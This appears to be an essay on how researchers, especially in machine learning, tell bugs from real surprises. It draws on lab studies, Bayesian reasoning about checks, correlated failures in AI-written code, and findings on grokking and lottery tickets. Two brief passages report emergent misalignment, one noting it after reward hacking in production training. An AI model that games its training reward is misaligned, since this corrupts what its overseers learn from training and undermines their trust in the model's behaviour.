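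Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 of the meetings, four from each of three molecular biology laboratories. They classified each result as consistent or inconsistent with the scientists' predictions. When a result was inconsistent, they noted whether the scientists blamed a problem with the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, or offered a theoretical explanation.

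| Results | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 417 | |
| Inconsistent with the prediction | 223 | 53% of all results |
| Blamed on the method at first | 196 | 88% of inconsistent results |
| Followed up with further experiments | 154 | 69% of inconsistent results |
| Recurred in the follow-up | 84 | 55% of those followed up |
| Explained by theory after recurring | 51 | 61% of those that recurred |

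The scientists at first offered theoretical explanations for only 12% of the inconsistent results, but they did so 61% of the time once a result had recurred. Interviews after the meetings suggested that they were cautious because they knew how common experimental mistakes are.

The scientists followed up at least 65% of the results they blamed on the method. Even if they followed up all 27 of the results they explained by theory, the other 127 follow-ups must have been of results they blamed on the method.

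The scientists checked expected results much less closely than unexpected ones and usually went straight to the next planned experiment. A mistake that happens to produce the predicted result can easily go unnoticed this way.

The figures are based on the scientists' own explanations, which nobody checked independently, so they don't establish whether the scientists were right. Even among the 84 results that recurred, the scientists blamed the method for 33.

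### How many results were unexpected?

In a talk reported by Times Higher Education, Dunbar said that more than half of the experiments in his recordings had produced unexpected results, and that he never saw scientists suddenly propose a theory because of a single unexpected finding. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the 27 results that the biologists immediately explained by theory, unless he meant a new general theory rather than an explanation of one result.

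The share of unexpected results depends on how researchers define "unexpected". In *How Scientists Reason*, a thesis supervised by Dunbar, Baker (1994) analysed four meetings of an immunology laboratory. Judging by its size and subject, this was the laboratory that the 2004 paper left out. Dunbar's own account seems to describe the same meetings, since it reports the same numbers of experimental conditions and group comments, but it gives a different count of unexpected results.

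| Count | Expected | Unexpected | Exploratory or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 22 | 27 | 21 |
| Dunbar | 22 | 18 | 30 |

If we leave out exploratory results, unexpected findings make up 55% of the total by Baker's count and 45% by Dunbar's. Baker notes that the presenters had a stated hypothesis for only 18 of the 27 unexpected findings, and the other nine probably account for the difference.

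The same choice would matter in deep learning, where many expectations rest on habit. Someone counting unexpected results would have to decide whether to include those that contradict a habit rather than a hypothesis.

### Which surprises the scientists pursued

The immunologists spent far more time on unexpected findings than on expected ones, making 176 comments about unexpected findings and 23 about expected ones. Baker also sorted the passages of reasoning by purpose. Of the passages in which group members tried either to explain away an unexpected finding or to build a theory from it, only 10% were attempts to explain it away.

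This seems to contradict the finding that the other biologists first blamed 88% of unexpected results on their methods. Part of the difference may be real, since the samples came from different laboratories. But the studies also measured different things. If a presenter blamed the method in one sentence and the group then discussed theories for ten minutes, the 2004 paper could count the result as blamed on the method, while Baker would record mostly theory.

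The immunologists proposed new hypotheses for 14 of the 27 unexpected findings, and a few findings took up most of the discussion. They proposed hypotheses for all six findings that contradicted the presenter's hypothesis and came from a main experimental condition, but for only 8 of the other 21. They also favoured findings they knew enough to interpret. Some results drew no comments or hypotheses from anyone at the meeting, however odd they were.

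Baker warns that it can be a mistake to neglect an odd result from a control. Suppose a network trained on randomly shuffled labels still does well on the test set. The shuffling may have failed, or test answers may have leaked into training, and either fault could spoil the main experiment too. Such a result is tempting to ignore because it doesn't bear directly on the researcher's hypothesis.

Dunbar also found that scientists' responses to surprises depended on timing. Early in a project, they ignored surprises that contradicted only a minor assumption, such as one they had made to get an experiment working, but paid attention to those that contradicted a central assumption of their field. Late in a project, they paid attention to all surprises. Ignoring minor early surprises saves effort, but researchers risk missing discoveries such as grokking, in which a network suddenly improves after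 days of extra training. Grokking contradicts no central theory, so a busy researcher could easily overlook it.

### A simulation with students

Fugelsang and colleagues then tested how people weigh theory against data. They asked 32 participants to judge whether a red pill caused happiness. Sometimes the participants first read that the pill raised the level of a brain chemical linked to mood. At other times they read that it stopped the growth of a bacterium with no direct link to mood, or that nobody knew what was in it.

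The participants then saw 40 cases, one at a time, each showing whether a person had taken a red or a blue pill and whether that person was happy. Happiness was 70 percentage points more likely after the red pill than after the blue one in the strong version of the data, and 30 points more likely in the weak version. After every ten cases, the participants rated the chance that the red pill caused the happiness, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

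Participants gave higher ratings to the strong data than to the weak data, but the gap depended on the story. It averaged 2.03 points with the plausible story, 1.67 with no story and 1.27 with the implausible one. With the implausible story, the gap grew as participants saw more cases. After 40 cases, the story no longer made a statistically significant difference to the size of the gap.

When the story led participants to expect an effect but the data showed only a weak one, they accepted the data after a few cases. They needed more cases to accept a strong effect when the story had led them to expect none. If researchers behave the same way, they may check surprising successes carefully but give up too soon on ideas that seem to fail.

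However, 40 cases from one experiment are weaker evidence than 40 separate experiments, because if somebody had mixed up the pills, all 40 cases would have been wrong. Similarly, testing a network on more examples makes its score more precise but doesn't reveal whether the test set leaked into training.

### Scientists examining their own data

For *That's Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data* (2001), Trickett, Trafton and colleagues filmed two astronomers studying images of a galaxy for 53 minutes and a physicist studying the output of a computer model for 15 minutes. They counted how often the scientists returned to each feature of the data soon after first noticing it.

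| Scientists | Further mentions of each anomaly | Further mentions of each expected feature |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomers | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| Physicist | 3.0 | 1.25 |

The scientists were also much more likely to propose a hypothesis about an anomaly than about an expected feature. The astronomers tested these hypotheses mainly by looking at other parts of the image, not by consulting theory. Trickett and colleagues contrast this with a study by Alberdi and others, in which botanists who found a plant that didn't fit a category mostly searched their theoretical knowledge for a new explanation.

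Of these cases, the physicist's is the closest to machine learning. He had built a model of how a laser acts on a small pellet, believed it was correct, and was inspecting its output before seeing the real measurements. An odd feature in the output could therefore have come from the physics or from a mistake in the program.

The study's evidence is thin because it covers only three scientists and 13 anomalies. The coding also favoured the result, because one sign of an anomaly was that a scientist questioned it, and people tend to keep discussing what they question. The study shows that these scientists did not ignore anomalies, but not that they explained them correctly.

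### What carries over to machine learning

Deep learning researchers need to adapt the biologists' habit of repeating an experiment before changing a theory. A biologist who repeats an experiment often grows new cells and mixes new solutions, so an accident such as contamination may not happen again. Rerunning a training script repeats its bugs, so the nearest equivalent is a run with new seeds and independently written code. In 2025 Neel Nanda, who had led the work on the network that adds by rotating, similarly advised people who use AI to write their code to rewrite key experiments by hand before publishing, in case the AI had introduced a bug.

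Deep learning researchers probably also give expected results too little scrutiny. Training bugs often raise no error, so a researcher who checks only surprising results won't look for them. The Chinchilla study, for example, was published with faulty error bars.

The biologists' percentages don't apply to deep learning, because laboratories that use living cells and those that train networks make different mistakes and need different amounts of time to check for them.

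### What senior researchers advise

Leo Gao, a machine learning researcher, advises people to treat any shocking result in their own experiment as 80% likely to be a bug "until proven otherwise". They should look for bugs before trying to explain the result, and remember that one may still be hidden. Gao also says that a good idea can take many attempts to work, and that researchers do best when they run experiments to satisfy their curiosity instead of planning the paper. Careful testing slows a project down, and Gao doesn't claim to know the right balance between care and speed.

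One reader's joking amendment was that a shocking result is 80% likely to be either a bug or a result from random-matrix theory, the mathematics of large tables of random numbers. An anomaly can be real but already known in another field. Double descent in linear regression is an example, since researchers use random-matrix theory to calculate its peak.

Nanda warns that the more exciting a result is, the more likely it is to be false. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a laboratory gets 1,000 results, and bugs affect 100 of them. Gains of more than 10 points appear in 2% of the sound results and 20% of those with bugs. Gains of more than 30 points appear in about 0.1% of the sound results and 10% of those with bugs. Bugs would then affect about half of the results with gains of more than 10 points, and about 90% of those with gains of more than 30.

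| Gain | Sound results | Results with a bug | Share with a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| More than 10 points | 18 | 20 | 53% |
| More than 30 points | 1 | 10 | 91% |

Bugs are uncommon in this laboratory, yet they cause nearly all of the most exciting results. This pattern depends on bugs producing large gains much more often than real improvements do. That is plausible for leakage, which can make a score almost perfect, but less so for the many bugs that make a network slightly worse.

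Nanda recommends different degrees of doubt at different stages of a project. His guide, *How I Think About My Research Process*, divides the work into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up. During exploration, he advises researchers to move fast, follow their curiosity and learn to tell interesting anomalies from boring ones. Once they have a definite hypothesis, they should look for other explanations, compare their method with strong alternatives and check for bugs. If a test gives a strange result, they may need to go back to exploring.

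He also thinks researchers can be too sceptical while exploring. Somebody who refuses to work out what an unproven idea would imply can't design a good test of it. A false belief does little harm at this stage, as long as the researcher keeps running varied experiments that could expose it.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and GPT-3, addressed the opposite problem in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. An experiment may contradict a correct idea because the code has an undiscovered bug. To decide whether to keep debugging or give up, Sutskever relies on what he calls a top-down belief, a conviction that something like the idea has to work. He bases his own convictions on simplicity, beauty and a careful comparison with the brain. For example, he thinks the brain's neurons matter because there are so many of them, while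 its folds probably don't.

Researchers mistake bugs for findings often enough to take the problem seriously. One programmer learning the field set up a network's attention mechanism incorrectly in several experiments and concluded that attention didn't do much. Anyone who knew that attention is central to modern language models would have suspected the code.

But a strong belief can also keep a researcher working on a bad idea for years. Nanda observes that beginners often become confident in their ideas well before they learn to recognise bad ones. Sutskever's record doesn't prove that strong beliefs help researchers, because interviewers seek out people whose convictions proved right. He was describing his own way of working and said that other people work differently.

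A control can help when researchers can't rely on their own conviction. Fugelsang and colleagues mention that biologists often include a "known standard", a condition whose correct result they already know. A machine learning researcher can do the same by running the code on a task it should solve. If it fails there too, the code probably has a bug. If it succeeds, the new idea is more likely to be wrong, although there could still be a bug in the part of the code that implements it.

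### Three different mistakes

These researchers seem to disagree about whether to trust surprises, but they are mostly trying to prevent different mistakes.

| Situation | Possible mistake | Advice that helps |
|---|---|---|
| A result looks surprisingly good, but a bug caused it | Believing a false surprise | Look for bugs before explaining the result (Gao), and doubt exciting results most (Nanda) |
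| A sound idea seems to fail because of a bug | Dropping a true idea | Keep debugging if there are strong reasons to expect success (Sutskever) |
| An odd but real effect appears beside the main question | Overlooking a true surprise | Follow curiosity while exploring (Nanda) |

Gao and Sutskever would often both look for a bug next. If a researcher has good reasons to think that an idea will work, its failure is a surprise, so Gao's rule applies too. If a thorough search finds no bug, Gao would let the researcher start explaining the result, whereas Sutskever might go on believing that the experiment is wrong.

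Researchers who debug only when a result disappoints them bias their findings, because they remove bugs that hurt their idea and keep any that help it. They can avoid this by choosing the checks in advance and running them whatever the result.

Researchers have to notice an oddity before they can check whether a bug caused it. *On Emergent Misalignment* traces the discovery of emergent misalignment to "That's funny…", the remark Isaac Asimov associated with the best science. Betley's team noticed one odd answer and kept asking questions.

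### What the short form leaves out

Gao's advice gives researchers a next step for surprises in their own experiments, and it applies only until they have checked the result. A busy mentor may shorten all this to "surprises are usually bugs", which is easy to remember but gives people a reason to stop instead of investigating.

Suppose a student sees test accuracy jump overnight, remembers the short form of the advice and restarts the run. If the jump was real, the student has missed a discovery. If a bug caused it, the bug is still in the code and may be distorting results that look normal. An hour of checking might have prevented either outcome. The biologists did better because they usually distrusted a surprise and then followed it up.

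The short form also omits the fact that the amount of proof needed depends on the stage of the project. Students who demand proof of every oddity in the first week will explore very little, but if they are still just following their curiosity when they write the paper, they may publish a result caused by a bug. Students who have heard only about surprising results that turned out to be false also have no warning that a bug can make a good idea fail.

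### What a count would need

Gao's 80% is a rule of thumb. Nanda is also making a personal judgement when he estimates that at least half of papers are nearly useless because the researchers were not sceptical enough. To measure these rates, someone would have to follow machine learning researchers as Dunbar followed biologists, and improve on his method in several ways.

The researchers would need to write down their predictions before each run, including how large a difference would surprise them. Even Dunbar interviewed the presenters after they had some of their data, and Baker sometimes had to rely on the presenters' memories of what they had expected. Exploratory runs with no prediction would need a separate category.

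The count would also have to include every surprise, including those nobody pursued. Of the 223 inconsistent results in the biology meetings, 84 recurred, 70 didn't and 69 had no follow-up, so the share that would have recurred could be anywhere from 38% to 69%.

Someone other than the original researcher should then look for the cause, using new seeds, different measures and independent code. The researchers' own explanations should not be accepted as the answer. For the same reason, the biologists' explanations can't confirm Gao's estimate that 20% of shocking results in machine learning are not bugs. The biologists eventually explained at least 51 of their 223 inconsistent results (23%) by theory, which is a similar share, but those explanations were their own beliefs about ordinary surprises.

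The investigators should check a random sample of expected results just as thoroughly. Otherwise, they could learn how often surprises come from bugs, but not whether surprises come from bugs more often than expected results do.

The sample would have to be fairly large. If 80 out of 100 independent surprises turned out to be bugs, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. With 20 surprises and the same rate, it would be about 18. One bug can cause several surprises in the same project, which would increase the real uncertainty. Beginners probably write more bugs than experts, so the investigators would also need to report the rate separately by experience level.

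## How much checking a surprise deserves

Nobody has counted how often surprising results in machine learning come from bugs, but a researcher who sees a strange curve still has to decide whether to spend an hour on it, a month, or no time at all. The right choice depends on how likely the effect is to be real, how well checks can separate real effects from mistakes, how much time and compute the checks take, and how important the effect would be if it were real.

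### Duhem's problem

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early twentieth century, pointed out that no prediction follows from a hypothesis alone. A physicist also needs assumptions about the instruments and surroundings, and a good deal of other theory, to predict the outcome of an experiment. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or something else the physicist relied on is wrong, but the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed", as Duhem puts it in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

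When a network has memorised its training set and its test accuracy later jumps, the researcher may have been wrong to expect it to stay bad at new examples. But the script may also have split the data incorrectly, the score may not measure what it should, or the random seed may have been unusual. The jump alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Astronomers have guessed both rightly and wrongly in this situation. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, astronomers again proposed an unknown planet, which they called Vulcan. There was no such planet, and the orbit remained unexplained until Einstein's general relativity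 replaced Newton's theory.

Looking for a bug first, the Neptune strategy, is a good approach, but it needs a stopping point because a researcher can always imagine one more bug.

A researcher who finds a bug still has to fix it and rerun the experiment to see whether the surprise goes away. Reiter (2025), in *do a sanity check on your experiments*, notes that even well-tested commercial software has at least one bug per 100 lines, and that research code is probably worse. A 1,000-line script should therefore contain ten or more bugs, most of which have nothing to do with the surprise.

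### The odds after each check

Bayes' rule gives a way to divide the blame. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the effect is real divided by the probability that it isn't. After the effect passes a check,

new odds = old odds × (chance that a real effect passes ÷ chance that a mistake passes).

Gao's rule of thumb that a shocking result is 80% likely to be a bug gives starting odds of 1 to 4 that the result is real. To keep the example to two possibilities, "mistake" covers artefacts and lucky runs as well as bugs. The pass rates in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

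| Check passed | Real effects that pass | Mistakes that pass | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the effect is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 20% |
| New seeds | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 28% |
| Independent code | 90% | 10% | 9 | 78% |
| Matched control | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 94% |

Real effects sometimes fail to replicate. Some networks generalise with one seed and not with another, and a rewritten script may leave out an important detail or contain its own bug.

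Repeating a surprising result with new seeds barely changes the odds that it is real, because the code stays the same. New seeds expose a lucky run, but a script that leaks test answers will leak them with every seed. If all mistakes were of that kind, they would pass this check as often as real effects do, and passing it would not change the odds at all.

Although passing a rerun with new seeds does little to confirm a surprise, failing one is strong evidence against it. Only 5% of real effects fail, compared with 40% of mistakes, so a failure divides the odds that the effect is real by eight and lowers the probability from 20% to 3%.

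### Checks that share a weakness

Multiplying the odds is valid only if each pass rate applies to the mistakes that survived the earlier checks. Suppose that the 40% of mistakes that fail on new seeds are lucky runs, and the other 60% are coding errors that recur every time. The first batch of seeds removes all the lucky runs. Further batches can't remove the coding errors, so the probability stays at 28%. A researcher who multiplied the odds by 1.6 for each of ten batches would wrongly arrive at 96%.

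Independently written code can share weaknesses too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether people who program separately make independent mistakes. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and they did not discuss the work with each other. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would predict, and on some inputs eight failed together.

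AI coding agents do the same. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents running on models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Two people who reimplement an experiment from the same vague paragraph in a paper could also make the same mistake.

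Two versions of a program are more likely to share errors when the same model writes both. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model had written all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain.

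In the worked example, suppose that the same AI model writes both the original experiment and the "independent" version, and that 40% of mistakes survive that check instead of 10%. The probability is 47% instead of 78% after the check, and 80% instead of 94% after the control.

Rewriting the code is still useful. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68% of the groups never failed. But new code won't reveal a fault in something both versions use. If the test examples are already in the training file, any correct program that reads the file will reproduce the leak, and only new test data will expose it.

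### Where the probabilities come from

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks this kind of calculation doesn't solve Duhem's problem. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996), she examines Jon Dorling's example about the moon's motion. Newton's theory, together with the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter, gave the wrong value for a slow change in the moon's speed. Dorling supposed that a scientist gave the theory a probability of 90% and the assumption 60%. The scientist also thought the observed value was 50 times as likely if the assumption was false as if only the theory was false. Bayes' rule then gives the theory a probability of 89.7% and the assumption 0.3%.

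Mayo objects that someone who swapped the theory and the assumption in all of these judgements, including the 50-to-1 comparison, would blame the theory just as confidently. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so Duhem's problem becomes one of justifying the numbers. Mayo would instead ask whether the assumption has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have exposed an error if there had been one. Until it has, nobody has grounds to blame the theory, and "we don't know yet" is an acceptable answer.

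This is a strong objection to Dorling's use of the rule, which depends almost entirely on opinions. It is weaker here, because researchers could measure the pass rates. They could plant known bugs in working code and count how many get past each check, as Gwardys did with an automatic checker, though real bugs may be harder to catch than planted ones. A severe test is one that few mistakes pass, so independent code is a better check than more seeds under both Mayo's approach and the Bayesian one.

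The starting probability remains a guess. The next table shows how much it matters, with the same three checks and pass rates.

| Starting probability | After new seeds | After independent code | After a matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 13% | 39% |
| 5% | 8% | 43% | 77% |
| 20% | 28% | 78% | 94% |
| 50% | 61% | 93% | 98% |

After three passes, a sceptic who started with a 5% probability that the effect is real and an enthusiast who started at 50% would both think it is probably real. Three passes aren't enough for someone who started at 1%, which might suit a result that contradicts much earlier evidence.

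### Costs, and which check to do first

Suppose a one-day check would settle whether an effect is real, and the researcher would drop the matter without it. If the effect is real with probability p, and a real effect is worth V days of work, the check is worth pV days on average. It should be done if pV is more than one day. At p = 20%, V must be more than five days.

Five days is a low threshold for a new phenomenon, and the actual threshold is lower because finding a bug is useful too. If catching the bug now saves one day of confusion later, the average gain is 0.2V + 0.8 days, which exceeds the one day spent checking as long as V, the value of a real effect, is more than one day. So even someone who firmly expects to find a bug should usually check.

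Real checks are imperfect, and some take a lot of time. Suppose new seeds take half a day of the researcher's time, a matched control takes two days, independent code takes five, and the researcher stops at the first failure. Checking in that order takes 3.2 days on average, because most mistakes are caught before anyone has to rewrite the code. The reverse order takes 5.6 days. An effect that passes all three checks has the same 94% probability of being real in either order.

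A rough guide is to divide the cost of each check by its chance of ending the investigation, and to start with the lowest result. That usually gives something like this order:

1. Look at the raw outputs and some training examples, check the loss at the start of training, and rescore the existing answers with a graded measure. None of this needs a new training run.
2. Repeat the run with several new seeds.
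3. Train a matched control that differs only in the supposed cause.
4. Rewrite the important parts of the code independently and test on newly made data.
5. Ask another group to reproduce the result.

The post *my most common advice for junior researchers* also recommends quick sanity checks, because researchers often lose days or months to a fruitless idea, though it warns that people can take this advice too far. The checks can be simple. Reiter describes how people found many errors in ReproHum, a project on repeating published experiments, by following up odd numbers. In one case, two systems had identical performance.

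The best order for these checks can depend on the type of surprise. A nearly perfect score suggests leakage, so testing on new data should come early. Rerunning with different random seeds should come first for a gain of two points, which suggests luck.

The three checks in the example would reject about 23% of real effects, so a researcher has reason to find out what caused a failure and shouldn't always give up. If the researcher gives up at the first failure, an effect must be worth about 21 days to justify starting.

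The decision to stop checking also depends on how much of other people's time a mistake would waste. At 94% confidence, there is a 6% chance that the result is a mistake. Another five-day check that would settle the question is worthwhile if publishing a false result would waste more than about 85 days of work. A false result could easily waste that much in a striking paper that dozens of groups will try to build on, but not in a note to a colleague.

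### What a real anomaly is worth

All of this assumes that a real effect is worth something. Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that the best-known ones are worth as much as researchers think. Their examples are double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis, an idea about small networks inside large ones. People who build real systems seldom have to deal with any of the three, yet the papers that introduced them had 7,272 citations together by June 2025, and 389 papers at three large conferences in 2024 mentioned at least one by name.

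For double descent, their main evidence is that ordinary regularisation removes the peak. For grokking, they point out that nearly all the examples come from small artificial datasets and that the delay shrinks as the dataset grows. One attempt to find ordinary grokking in more realistic tasks failed, and researchers who produced it with images had to make the network's starting parameters larger. The curve also often looks dramatic because it plots accuracy, which changes more abruptly than the loss.

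Jeffares and van der Schaar think these puzzles are still useful as extreme cases for testing broad theories, such as the textbook account of bias and variance. They object to explanations that fit one puzzle and predict nothing else. They also respond to the objection that nobody can tell in advance which research will be useful, arguing that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one and that funding bodies rely on such estimates all the time.

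The argument is partly circular because it covers only phenomena that don't feature prominently in practice. Extending it to every surprise would be a mistake. Its examples don't include emergent misalignment, which other researchers have reported after reward hacking in production training.

The puzzles have also led to practical methods. Grokking experiments exposed the rounding error in the softmax, a calculation that nearly every classifier and language model uses. Double descent inspired rules for setting different learning speeds in different layers. In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) traced grokking to training that moves faster along some directions in parameter space than along others. They rescaled the updates so that training moves at the same speed along all the main directions. Networks then grokked much sooner, and in some cases the plateau vanished.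 Speeding up grokking is useful only for tasks that have a plateau, so the softmax repair is the better example of a general benefit.

Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves cite several of these methods as evidence that the value comes from by-products. That seems right, but it doesn't make the original surprise less worth checking. Suppose, for illustration, that one real anomaly in 20 leads to something worth 1,000 days of work and the other 19 lead to nothing. A real anomaly is then worth 50 days on average, well above the 21 needed to justify the three checks.

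### Lottery tickets

Engineers have long known that they can prune a trained network, deleting most of its parameters, without losing accuracy. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) reports that pruning can remove over 90% of them. But people who trained the small network from scratch found that it learned badly, so training a large one first may be less wasteful than it seems.

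Frankle and Carbin found an exception. They recorded the random starting value of every parameter, trained the full network, and deleted the parameters that mattered least. They then reset the remaining parameters to their starting values and trained the small network alone. It learned well from these values but not from new random values drawn in the same way, so the particular starting values mattered. The name "lottery ticket hypothesis" comes from the idea that a large network contains many small subnetworks, like lottery tickets, and that a few of them happen to start with winning numbers.

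The claim later became more cautious. Frankle's MIT doctoral thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, showed that typical image networks contain such subnetworks "from an early point in training". Frankle reset the parameters to their values at that point instead of at the start. Two controls supported the result, since giving the subnetwork new starting values spoiled it, and so did shuffling which parameters to delete.

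The finding raised hopes of training networks with much less computation. But the only reliable way to find a winning ticket is to train the large network first, preferably many times, deleting a few more parameters each time. If each round deletes 20% of the remaining parameters, it takes 11 rounds to get below 10% of the original number. The researcher has then done 11 training runs to find a network that could have reduced the computation needed for one of them. Those savings would also be hard to achieve in practice, because computer chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers and gain little speed when scattered entries are missing. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that the method is very sensitive to the training settings.

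Frankle agrees with much of this. In 2023 he said he no longer thought people should research lottery tickets, though he said the paper still had lessons for how to do science. In Scallan's interview *Embracing empiricism* (2026), he said that when he sees new papers on finding the tickets, he generally tells people to "find something more relevant to work on".

Frankle thinks his paper's lasting contribution was to show that experiments alone could produce real knowledge about neural networks. In 2018 many computer scientists wanted a theorem. When he was applying for academic jobs, someone asked whether he planned to do anything "principled", meaning mathematical proof. It is hard to say how much the paper changed that attitude, and Frankle describes the paper as part of a wider trend. Jeffares and van der Schaar say it also had some influence on methods that compress language models or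 fine-tune only a small part of them.

Lottery tickets are real, but they never led to the application people hoped for. More checking in 2018 would not have revealed this, because the experiments were sound. Nobody knew whether the tickets could be found with little compute.

### Grokking-like delays in language models

Studies of language models have challenged the claim that grokking rarely occurs in practice. But the grokking reported in those studies resembles the original effect less closely than you'd expect from the shared name.

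Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten saved copies of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE had seen most of its training text only about once, unlike the small networks that grok after thousands of passes. They counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it fell and stayed low, and compared the timing of memorisation with the model's scores on tests of mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. The scores tended to rise only after the model had memorised a good deal of related text, and mathematics and programming required the most. Each group of texts had its own delay, so the whole model did not grok at a single moment. Li and colleagues call this local grokking.

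They also examined how text moved through the model. Each layer of OLMoE contains many small networks, called experts, and passes each piece of text through only a few of them. After the loss on a text had levelled off, the text's route through the experts kept changing and became more like the routes of other texts. This suggests that the model was still reorganising what it had learned.

The sharpest curves deserve some suspicion because the team grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently. Any group chosen this way will show a jump at that point. This grouping partly explains the steepness of the curves, but not the delay. The team also fine-tuned each saved copy of the model before testing it, so the pattern may not come from the original training alone, as Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pre-Training Analogue of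 Grokking in Language Models*.

Muckatira and colleagues tried to get closer to the original definition. They trained small language models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, and tested whether the models preferred a correct sentence such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" to the same sentence with "this sketches". They split the sentence pairs by whether the key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", had appeared word for word in the training text. The models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases first, and usually reached it on the unfamiliar ones between 100 and 900 training steps later.

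As a control, the team randomly split the same sentences into groups of the same sizes 1,000 times. Random splits rarely produced such a long delay. A continuous measure of the models' preference improved over the same period, so the 80% cut-off didn't create the change. But phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which may make those sentences easier from the beginning, and a random split can't test for that. A better control would compare familiar and unfamiliar phrases made of equally common words.

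The team also chose grammar tests that could show a delay. Only six of the 67 available tests met its criteria, and five of those showed a delay. This result shows that such delays exist, but not that they are typical. They are also short, unlike the thousandfold delay in Power and colleagues' best-known run.

Some reports use the word "grokking" for a plateau followed by a jump, without any gap between training and test performance. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned facts from invented biographies, with accuracy that stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply. During the plateau, the models had already learned the standard wording of the sentences and relied on it for their answers. They had only begun to learn about the individual people. A model in that state might predict that a birthplace comes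 next but not which birthplace is right for that person.

Reinforcement learning can produce an even sharper change. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models from two families earned almost no reward on difficult programming tasks for a long time, then improved abruptly. This isn't grokking by the usual definition, because the improvement was on the training problems themselves, which the models had not already fitted.

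*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) explains such jumps mathematically in a simplified setting. The model earns a reward on a long problem only if it gets every step right or makes a lucky guess, so at first it can learn almost nothing from long problems. Meanwhile, training on shorter problems keeps improving the skills the long ones need, even after the model gets the short ones right. Once those skills are good enough, the model begins to earn rewards on the long problems and its performance rises quickly. The theory predicts a long plateau when the next problems are much harder than the ones the model has mastered.

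Grokking in its original form remains mostly a laboratory effect, as Jeffares and van der Schaar argue, but these studies show that delayed improvement matters to people who train language models and have to decide when to stop. If they stop during a plateau, they may miss a later jump in performance, as early stopping would have missed grokking. Continuing is also risky. In one of the reinforcement learning runs, the model's performance surged, levelled off and then collapsed.
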